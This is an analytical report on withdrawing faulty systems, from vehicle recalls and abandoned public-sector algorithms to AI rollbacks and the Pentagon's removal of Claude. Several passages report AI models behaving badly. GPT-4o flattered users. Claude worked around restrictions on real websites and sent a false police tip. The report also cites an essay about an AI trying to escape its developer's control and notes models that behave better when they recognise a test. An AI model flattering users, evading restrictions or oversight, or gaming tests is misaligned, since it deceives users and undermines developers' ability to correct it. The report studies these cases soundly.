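Tesla's recall of Autopilot shows how hard it can be to fix a usage problem remotely. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed, but the driver has to watch the road. NHTSA began investigating it in 2021 and closed the investigation with *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which describes an analysis of 956 crashes. Investigators set aside 489 because the data were insufficient or the crash was unrelated, and sorted the other 467 into three patterns. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In the other two patterns, the car left the road, either on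 a slippery surface or after the driver had accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering. Foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

NHTSA raised its concerns with Tesla in October 2023, and in December Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles, though it said it disagreed with the regulator's findings (Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024)). The repair was a software update that enlarged warnings on some models, monitored drivers more closely, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. About 90 percent of the vehicles had the update by the spring of 2024, and 98.8 percent had it by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a visit to a dealer reach a completion rate near this.

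But in April 2024 NHTSA had opened another inquiry, into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists 20 crashes in updated vehicles, spread across all three patterns. Testers who covered the camera that watches the driver found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. One part of the remedy was meant to make it obvious that the steering assistance had gone off, but drivers had to turn this feature on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while moving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the new monitoring since the recall.

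Twenty crashes do not prove that the update failed, because a remedy that halved the crash rate would still leave some crashes. To judge the update, NHTSA needed to know how far people had driven with Autopilot on, so it asked Tesla for the weekly distances with and without the update. The completion rate could not be used to judge whether the update worked because it measures only installations.

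Remote repair works better when the fault is easy to define. Tesla also recalled about 376,000 cars in 2025 because their power steering could fail, and fixed them with a software update. NHTSA closed its investigation in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). It is easy to tell whether a steering motor is helping the driver, but the Autopilot fault lay in how people behaved when using the system.

Waymo, a robotaxi company, has even more control than Tesla because it owns its cars. In September 2025, one of them slowed for a stopped school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. An update had made the software more likely to classify a car as blocking the bus and needing to move. Waymo decided on a correction 38 days after this first known event and had installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, day 56. Its safety board did not decide to call this a recall until December,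 after the repair was complete (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)).

The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure its cars would obey the law (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). Waymo refused, according to the district's account in CBT News. Waymo could have paused service in a few places for a few hours a day and kept operating elsewhere, so the cost of withdrawing doesn't easily explain the refusal.

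A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair. Most of the incidents it was examining had occurred after Waymo said the update was complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is some evidence of improvement, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

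| Recall | Vehicles | Share with the update | What NHTSA did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla power steering, 2025 | 376,241 | 99.9% by March 2026 | Closed its investigation |
| Tesla Autopilot, 2023 | 2,031,220 | 98.8% by the end of 2025 | Opened an inquiry into the remedy |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | 3,067 | 100% before Waymo filed the recall | Opened an inquiry into the remedy |

Waymo has also issued more than one recall for similar behaviour. Earlier in 2026 it recalled thousands of vehicles after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The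 Same Day*). The two freeway faults may have different causes, but they would look much the same to a passenger.

### How far the comparison with AI systems holds

Vehicle recalls have been less effective for decades because many recalled vehicles are never repaired. This is a minor problem for hosted AI models because developers can change them centrally, much as Waymo can update all its cars.

It is likely to be harder to check that a correction works in an AI model than in most car parts. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every 10,000 answers. The developer changes the model and checks 10,000 new answers. Even if the change did nothing, there is a 37 percent chance that all of them will be safe. To bring that chance down to 5 percent, the developer would have to check 30,000 answers and find them all safe, and the test questions would have to resemble what people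 really ask. A correction to a model may also not last as long as a replaced ignition switch, because the developer can loosen a filter in a later update, as Tesla altered its driver monitoring.

Developers and regulators may also disagree about whether there is a fault to correct. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and the company said its updated cars did better than people. That comparison is relevant, but it can also lead people to argue about averages when the cars have plainly broken the law. GM treated stalled engines as an inconvenience for years. An AI developer can more easily argue that there is no fault to correct when nobody has set an acceptable error rate in advance.

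Withdrawal can also disrupt users more than a recall does. A car owner normally gets the car back after a repair, and Tesla's customers kept Autopilot throughout its recall. If a developer withdraws a hosted model before a corrected version is ready, every customer loses it at once, including those with no substitute. A developer that can reach all its users therefore has a reason to hesitate that a carmaker mailing recall letters does not, and its customers may ask it to wait.

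## AI systems that were withdrawn, and those that were not

Organisations seldom have to report withdrawing an AI system, because most AI systems are not regulated products like cars or medical devices. Researchers therefore rely mainly on cases that reached the press, a court or a database of AI incidents. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 systems that critics wanted abandoned, from chatbots to software that allocates welfare benefits. Their owners had abandoned 24 by the time of the study, and the other 16 were still in use.

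These numbers are not a success rate, because Johnson and colleagues chose cases that covered many fields and had enough public documents to build a timeline. They also counted a system as abandoned if at least one user had dropped it. PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, is on the list because some American police departments dropped it, although others kept it.

### How campaigns against an algorithm proceed

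The campaigns tended to go through six phases, which could repeat or be skipped. In the discovery phase, the public learns that a system exists or does harm. In diagnosis, critics gather evidence, and in dissemination they take it to a wider audience. In dialogue, the owner responds, sometimes by attacking the critics. In the decision phase, the owner decides whether to repair the system, abandon it or leave it alone. The last phase, death, covers the move away from the system and any redress for past harm. In most of these cases, outsiders noticed the fault, and the owner acted after they made it public.

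Arkansas took three years to withdraw RUGS, an algorithm that decided how many hours of home care people would receive through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Many disabled people lost hours under it. One wrote to ask the state to turn the algorithm off and go back to assessment by people, and nobody in the state government could explain why that person's hours had been cut. Officials resisted, and gave up RUGS only after a state court invalidated it. They then had to scramble for another way to allocate care, which included training human assessors.

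Attachment to the system may have had little to do with the delay. Fewer hours of care cost the state less, so the agency that had to decide whether to withdraw the system could save money from the same cuts that harmed patients. The state eventually paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs. Hundreds of others with similar cuts received nothing, and interRAI, which had developed the algorithm, did not have to contribute.

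Johnson and colleagues compared systems that fell within days with those that lasted for years and identified seven factors.

| Factor | Withdrawal was easier or faster when | Withdrawal was harder or slower when |
|---|---|---|
| Who encounters the system | Consumers used it themselves | An organisation used it to judge people who might not know about it |
| The owner's purpose | The owner stated it openly, so critics could contest it | Critics had to work out what the system was for |
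| Dependencies | It was a stand-alone product, such as a chatbot | Other procedures relied on it |
| Public notice | The owner announced it before use | The public found out months or years later |
| Access | Outsiders could test it | Only the owner's staff could run it |
| Visibility of criticism | The press covered it or posts went viral | The owner settled complaints privately |
| Law and oversight | A rule banned the use outright | Courts had to interpret older laws |

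The dependencies factor is the same as workflow dependence. Having a fallback seems to matter a lot. British exam boards already had teachers' assessments to fall back on, so they could rescind every A-level grade that an algorithm had adjusted. Arkansas had to build its fallback after the court's decision.

An organisation can withdraw a system without a fallback if the pressure is strong enough. The US National Eating Disorders Association had recently dismissed its helpline staff when activists reported that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving harmful advice. An executive accused one critic of lying, then retracted the accusation after other users objected. The association took Tessa down even though it no longer had the staff who might have replaced it.

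Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice. Withdrawals forced by courts or regulators were expensive and took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for Medicaid recipients in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time. Withdrawals could come much faster after press coverage. Oregon's human services department had worked for four years on a tool for screening reports of child abuse, and decided to drop it two weeks after an Associated Press story. It is hard to know how much the story contributed, because serious faults attract journalists and give owners a reason to stop. Johnson and colleagues worked from public documents and suspect that some owners had financial reasons they never mentioned.

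Most owners who abandoned a system did not revisit its past decisions, so nobody rescreened rejected job applications or reopened closed child-welfare cases. Vendors also kept selling their systems. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the company renamed itself Geolitica, and another police technology company later bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property.

### What publicity hides

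*Automating Public Services* (Redden and colleagues, 2022) examined a larger collection of 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had cancelled or paused. Their reasons included doubts within the agencies about whether the systems worked, as well as lawsuits, critical reporting and protest. Because every system in the collection had been stopped, the collection can help explain why agencies stop, but not how they differ from agencies that continue. That comparison also requires cases like the 16 that Johnson and colleagues found still in use.

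Neither collection shows how often organisations withdraw faulty systems. Suppose there are 1,000 faulty systems, the press covers 50, and owners withdraw 30 of those 50. A researcher who sees only the publicised cases finds a withdrawal rate of 60 percent. If owners withdraw 95 of the other 950, the true rate is 12.5 percent. The true rate could also be higher than 60 percent, since companies may replace many bad models in routine updates that outsiders never hear about. If they withdraw 665 of the 950 this way, the true rate is almost 70 percent.

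Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, tried to find some of the hidden cases. They first searched the 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and found 91 in which an organisation had abandoned a system. They then asked people who work on AI about their own projects. Twenty-eight eligible people replied, describing 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and 5 that continued although the respondent thought they should have stopped. The table gives the number of cases in which each kind of reason played a part. Where it gives two numbers, the paper reports different counts in different places.

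| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Practitioners' survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from users, staff and others | 45 or 48 | 8 |
| Law and regulation | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor performance | 23 or 26 | 14 |
| Shortage of money, expertise or computing power | 4 | 9 |
| Priorities and relations within the organisation | 3 or 10 | 9 |

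Ethical concerns appear in 89 percent of the public cases and 18 percent of the practitioners' cases. Some of this gap may come from how the cases were collected, since journalists can see a discriminatory result more easily than an overspent budget, and a database of harms will contain harmful systems. The gap therefore does not establish that organisations drop systems for practical reasons before deployment and for ethical ones afterwards, even though 77 of the 91 public cases had been deployed and only one of the 12 abandoned systems in the survey clearly had.

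Costs may also have played a part in more than four of the public cases. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, objected that it produced misinformation. When Stanford took it offline, a university spokesperson talked about the cost of keeping it running. An organisation may find it easier to admit that a system is expensive than that it is harmful. But Stanford may really have withdrawn Alpaca because of the expense, in which case a cheaper system with the same fault would have stayed online.

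Of the cases in these collections, the five systems that continued come closest to escalation of commitment. In one, a respondent had warned that a tool for extracting details from leases would produce made-up details, but the client wanted to try an AI solution first. The respondents could be wrong about such projects, as the auditors in Keil, Mann and Rai's survey sometimes were. Five volunteers' examples are also far too few to estimate how common escalation is. Most respondents reported no formal process for deciding whether a system should go ahead, so perhaps no one had to defend continuing.

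Many withdrawals in the incident database did not last. Chappidi and Singh left out 52 of the 143 entries their search found, in part because owners had updated or reinstated the system. Uber stopped testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but resumed testing in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for assessing job applicants but kept the rest. That change may count as a success to someone who wants only the fault removed, but not to someone who objects to automated hiring.

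### Why one survey found 74 percent and another 18

Company surveys could avoid the bias towards publicised cases, but two from 2026 gave very different results. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reported that 74 percent of large companies had rolled back or shut down an AI agent for customer communications. *AI workflow gaps lead firms to scale back projects* (Tarre, 2026) cites a CambrianEdge.ai survey in which 18 percent of organisations had rolled back or abandoned AI initiatives.

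Much of the difference comes from who was surveyed. Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) describes a January survey of 2,527 directors and executives responsible for AI in customer communications, at companies with at least 1,000 employees in ten countries. The 74 percent rollback figure covers only companies that had deployed an agent. Sinch's *Pilot purgatory is over* (2026) puts that group at 62 percent of the sample, so about 46 percent of all the companies surveyed had rolled one back. CambrianEdge.ai surveyed 775 professionals in 104 organisations, including start-ups, law firms and schools as well as large companies. Some of these organisations may have had no deployed system to withdraw.

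The wording also differed. Sinch asked whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". A company could answer yes if it had restored the previous version for an afternoon or shut down just one of its 50 agents. The chance of answering yes also rises with time. A company with a 5 percent chance of a rollback each month has a 46 percent chance of at least one within a year and 71 percent within two years. CambrianEdge.ai's 18 percent refers to organisations that had rolled back or abandoned initiatives "entirely", according to the report as quoted by the news agency ANI in *AI Rollback* (2026). That sounds more drastic than restoring an earlier version.

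It is unclear whether the 18 percent is a share of organisations or of respondents, because Tarre describes it both ways. The first would be about 19 organisations, and the second about 140 people, some of them probably colleagues reporting the same event.

Both sponsors also sell products that their results seem to favor. CambrianEdge.ai offers a platform on which staff can use AI together, and blames the failures on a lack of collaboration. Sinch sells communications infrastructure, and argues that this infrastructure should do much of the safety work its respondents do. An independent panel company recruited Sinch's respondents, which helps reduce bias in who was surveyed but not in what they were asked.

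Sinch found a higher rollback rate, 81 percent, among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature. It attributes this to those companies monitoring their agents better and so catching faults that others miss. That may be right, but these companies may also have had more agents or used them for longer, and some may have built their safeguards because of an earlier failure. Sinch surveyed companies at only one point in time, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

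The surveys' results differ too much to give a reliable figure for how often organisations withdraw AI systems. At most, Sinch's result suggests that brief or partial withdrawal of customer-facing agents is quite common, particularly after leaks of personal data, which 31 percent of the companies gave as the reason. Neither percentage measures how often a company knew of a serious fault and left the system running. To measure that, a survey would have to ask companies about every serious fault they had found and how long each system stayed in use afterwards.

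### OpenAI and GPT-4o

Developers have documented a few withdrawals better. OpenAI's GPT-4o is an unusually useful case because the company withdrew versions of it under quite different conditions. OpenAI first withdrew an update that had made the model flatter users. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode in detail.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

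Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned with its tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests checked for flattery. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

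The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and was complete the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own data that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The flattering version was fully in service for about three days before OpenAI began to replace it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

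This account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in describing the release as a failure of measurement, but it does include the testers' unflattering warnings. The mistake before release does not look much like the sunk-cost effect. OpenAI had mostly favourable evidence and gave too little weight to the evidence that was hard to quantify.

After release, nearly everything favoured withdrawal. The update was only a few days old, so few people had come to rely on it. The previous version was ready to be restored, and users had been content with it. OpenAI controlled the servers and did not need anyone's permission. Its quick action is good evidence that a developer can reverse a recent change, but weak evidence of what it would do with a model that customers had used for a year.

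When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, about 15 months after introducing it. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred the way GPT-4o conversed. Both the effort of switching and personal attachment played a part. The fallback used in April had been an earlier version of this same model.

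The users' attachment to GPT-4o is a problem for anyone who hopes customers will help detect a misbehaving model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that GPT-4o was known for its people-pleasing style even without the April update. If a model's fault is telling people what they want to hear, some of the people it affects most will defend it.

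OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August because it had a newer model, and had not declared the old one unsafe. Restoring it took some computing power but avoided an argument with paying customers. The company might have resisted users' protests if it had found a serious fault in the model. The episode is better evidence of how quickly users can mobilise than of how OpenAI would treat a dangerous model.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date. The Decoder reported that by then only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day. That figure understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. The company said improvements in its newer models had made the change practical. Waiting six months had let most users leave on their own, which is a sensible way to retire a model unless it is harmful.

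Even then the withdrawal was partial, because GPT-4o stayed available through OpenAI's programming interface, and companies that had built products on it could keep using it (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026)). OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in the same way in March. It now routinely removes old models, at least where a newer one is ready and outside software does not have to change.

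### Withdrawals in the summer and autumn of 2026

Google withdrew a new AI feature even faster than OpenAI had reversed its update. On 30 July 2026 it added a tool to Google Earth that let users create artificial satellite images. The next day it announced that it was removing the tool because people were sharing images that seemed to break its rules (Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026)). Google acknowledged that mapping professionals had found good uses for the tool. It called the removal a rollback, but it was closer to a suspension, since Google said it would work on stronger safeguards.

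Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, described the withdrawal as more permanent. That week Meta also withdrew a photo tool from Instagram after seven days, according to Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*. Both companies kept the underlying products, and nobody had had time to depend on the new features. The public could also see the misuse directly, which fits Johnson and colleagues' finding that consumer products are withdrawn faster.

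In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing or internal use. Some of these websites were run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

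In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect the action and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). OpenAI took two days to recognise that its model had become too flattering, but hundreds of millions of people were there to notice. Anthropic's tests had no such public exposure, and a single message among many automated actions is easy to miss.

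The suspension covered every internal evaluation, not only the kind that had gone wrong. Without the live internet, the tests were also less like the conditions in which customers use the model. But Anthropic only restricted a tool and did not withdraw Claude from its customers or its own staff. This was a proportionate response if the fault was in the testing set-up. But if Claude had a general tendency to get around restrictions, cutting off the internet made that tendency less dangerous in tests without removing it.

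### Whether a developer would withdraw a model it depends on

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2024 that even very alarming evidence might not lead a developer to withdraw a valuable model. In his essay *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, he imagines a company whose AI systems do almost all its intellectual work, including its research on better AI. Staff who monitor the systems catch one trying to escape the company's control. Shlegeris would find this frightening, but he expects that many others at the company would find reasons to carry on.

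People who want to continue could point out that AI models often do strange things, and that this one had been trained on many stories in which machines escape. They could say that one incident proves little about what the model would do in general, or that if the company stopped, less careful competitors would overtake it. None of these arguments is foolish, and the people making them need not be hiding anything or defending an old decision. This makes the problem harder than persuading a stubborn manager.

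Whether an incident convinces people that a model is seriously untrustworthy depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. Suppose an untrustworthy model would have a 50 percent chance of producing the incident, and a harmless but erratic one a 10 percent chance. Someone who had thought the model was 5 percent likely to be untrustworthy should now put the chance at about 21 percent, while a colleague who had started at 1 percent should put it at only about 5 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same incident, but one may want to withdraw the model while the other wants to add a filter.

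Further tests could bring them closer to agreement. If a controlled experiment produced a result that was six times as likely from an untrustworthy model as from a trustworthy one, the first person's estimate would rise to 61 percent and the second's to 23 percent. A reproducible fault is therefore much harder to dismiss than a single incident. This is one objection to Shlegeris's pessimism, since a developer that has caught a model once can look for the behaviour again. But this requires a company willing to run the experiments promptly and a model that doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

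Another objection is that a developer can restrict a model without withdrawing it, for instance by requiring people to approve its riskier actions. O'Brien and colleagues proposed such restrictions for models already on the market, and Anthropic responded this way in October. Restrictions are cheaper than withdrawal, so companies are more likely to adopt them. But they are also easier to loosen, and a company could keep adding them without ever asking whether it should use the model at all, much as the managers of the European bank's payments project treated one symptom after another.

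Developers have also given up something valuable for safety. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision cost OpenAI future sales but did not affect its existing products. The case Shlegeris describes is harder because the company would lose a model that its own staff were using.

When he wrote the essay, an AI company run mostly by its own AI was hypothetical. By late 2026 it was partly real. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's filing to sell shares, which Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development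 work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of attempts at writing the code that runs models for customers. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

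These figures do not show that either company would stop working without its newest model. Lines of code are a crude measure of value, and engineers who direct an AI all day still know a great deal about the software. Most importantly, if a company withdrew its newest model, staff could go back to the previous one, so the company would lose only the newer model's improvements.

However, that difference can become large within months. If better models account for most of the rise in Claude's share of research from under 1 percent to 26 percent, going back to the model of six months earlier would undo most of the gain. If the rise came mainly from better software around the model and from staff learning how to use it, much of the gain would remain. Anthropic's figures do not separate these two causes, though their relative size largely determines how much a rollback would hurt. The earlier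 model may also have the same fault, particularly if the developer trained both models in a similar way.

A developer's reliance on its own model also makes the model's misbehaviour harder to investigate. Engineers now use the model for much of the work of finding the cause, then writing and testing a correction. Suspending the model slows this work, which has to be finished before the model can return, but if they keep using it, they are trusting a suspect system to help examine itself. They could avoid this by using an older model or a competitor's, provided that the company has kept one ready and its staff can work with it.

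The public cases give little reason to think that outsiders would force the withdrawal of a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it. Customers saw GPT-4o's flattery, and anyone could see the false satellite images, but the public may not know about internal misbehavior. Johnson and colleagues found that systems lasted longest when the public did not know there was anything to protest about. Staff might speak up, and some companies have promised in writing to halt under certain conditions. But the developer would usually hold the evidence, judge how serious it was, and bear the losses from stopping.

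Judging by past cases, developers seem likely to reverse a recent and visible fault within days, and to restrict a model's tools when they find misbehaviour internally. Nobody has publicly documented a developer withdrawing its best model from its own research because of the model's behaviour. Perhaps no company has yet found a fault that called for this, or perhaps one has and decided to keep using the model.

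## What happens when an AI tool in daily use is taken away

An organisation that chooses to withdraw an AI system can wait until withdrawal is easy, as OpenAI did when it let most users stop using GPT-4o before retiring it. Voluntary withdrawals therefore tend to make withdrawal look easier than it is. Forced removals are better evidence of how hard it is, because someone else picks the date. They have been rare, but service outages add some evidence, since users lose a tool for a few hours without warning.

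### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US military removed Anthropic's Claude from its systems in 2026. The Pentagon excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax contract terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had blocked government users' requests more than once, and Pentagon leaders feared a refusal in the middle of an operation. But the contract dispute, not a malfunction, set off the removal, so the case tests how hard it is to remove an AI tool but provides little evidence about whether an organisation would decide to act on a fault.

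The military quickly came to depend on Claude. Anthropic cleared the Pentagon's security hurdles for classified work in late 2024, and until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on classified networks (Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). In February 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were still negotiating, a senior official said that any break would need "an orderly replacement" (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

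On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk to national security" and barred military contractors from dealing with it, "effective immediately". He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six more months, to allow "a seamless transition" (Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). That made the deadline 2 September.

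The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after declaring it a security risk. In March, people familiar with its use told Reuters that Claude was still supporting operations in the conflict with Iran (Air Force Times). If Claude had been giving dangerously wrong answers, the Pentagon would have needed to stop using it at once, and no other language model was publicly known to be ready on the classified networks.

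Installing another model was easier than replacing what staff had built around Claude. A source close to Palantir, the software company that hosted Claude inside those networks, told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, described Claude as a chatbot that sat on top of existing software and could not launch weapons. That should have made it easier to remove than an agent acting on its own. But Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supplies intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used prompts and workflows that people had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One person familiar with Maven told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

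Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, also expected certification to be slow, and said it could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. Kahn was more worried about the operators. They had learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers needed a second look, and might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

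### Slow compliance

Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. A Pentagon technologist said some were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were in the middle of building automated workflows with Claude. Developers would lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. In some offices, staff went back to Microsoft Excel for queries that Claude had handled. One official said colleagues were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this" (Air Force Times).

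It is hard to tell whether this reluctance is escalation of commitment. An IT contractor said career IT staff hated the order because they had finally got operators comfortable with AI. They may have hated to see that effort wasted, or dreaded having to persuade the same operators to trust another model. Many also thought Claude was the better tool, which is a reason to keep it regardless of past effort.

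Some of the delay was deliberate. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Suppose switching costs an agency $600,000 now, $800,000 if it has to rush at the end, and nothing if the two sides settle first. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of a settlement is above 25 percent. A chance that high may have looked like a reasonable estimate in March, but the two sides were still in court in September.

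Organisations withdrawing a faulty system could face the same kind of delay. If staff expect the developer to repair a model within weeks, they have little reason to dismantle what they built on it, and a manager who orders them to do so may not notice for some time that few have complied. Staff might move faster if they believed the model was dangerous, though the Pentagon case offers no evidence on this.

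### How the forecasts compare with the outcome

Different parts of the military stopped using Anthropic's products at different times. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as*). The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until 1 September to remove Anthropic's products, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

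Meanwhile the Pentagon was signing up replacements. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and on 1 May the Pentagon made agreements with seven AI companies (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). An OpenAI product for unclassified work took longer, and the Pentagon approved it on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

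On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview that Claude had "already been replaced" and that there had been no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

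| Limit or forecast in March 2026 | What officials and Palantir later reported |
|---|---|
| Removal within 180 days, by 2 September | About 90 percent moved by 10 September, and Claude replaced by 11 October |
| 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system | Other models in use in Maven within about six months |
| Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven | All Maven work moved "months ago", as of 10 September |
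| Lost productivity | No operational impact, but no published measurements |

The Pentagon missed its deadline by only weeks. If Sankar was right, the removal took at most 219 days from the March order, about half the midpoint of Saunders's range. Saunders was forecasting certification, though, and the Pentagon may have shortened that process or certified new models within software it had already approved. An ordinary company or hospital probably could not count on a similar effort, because the Pentagon had an order from the top, large suppliers competing for the work, and a defence budget to pay for it.

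Michael's 90 percent figure is also hard to interpret because he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. The last tenth of a migration often contains the hardest cases.

It is unclear from public statements when Maven stopped using Claude. In March the rebuilding had not started, but the Marine Corps was already declining to use Claude in Maven. Michael said the Maven work ended "months" before September, and Sankar gave no date. These statements could all be true if commands switched one at a time, in which case some operators may have had Claude for several months while others did not.

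Both men had reasons to describe the change as painless. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic. Sankar's company sells software that lets customers switch between models, and he credits that feature with driving the company's commercial growth. The gloomier forecasts in March came partly from people who wanted to keep Claude. Accounts of the replacements also conflict. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either, but the IT contractor in March had complained that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently.

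One official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, and the official blamed missing features on GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified AI platform, which did not let the official build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. A version of Claude with the same restrictions might have been just as slow.

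Michael conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute. The military now uses models from several suppliers.

### Why the Pentagon removed everything at once

The law behind the exclusion allowed it only if less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, so Anthropic could argue that the Pentagon should have removed Claude from some uses and kept it for others. The D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny quotes the court's opinion, which accepted "a clean break" as a way to avoid the delay and expense of examining every use by every contractor.

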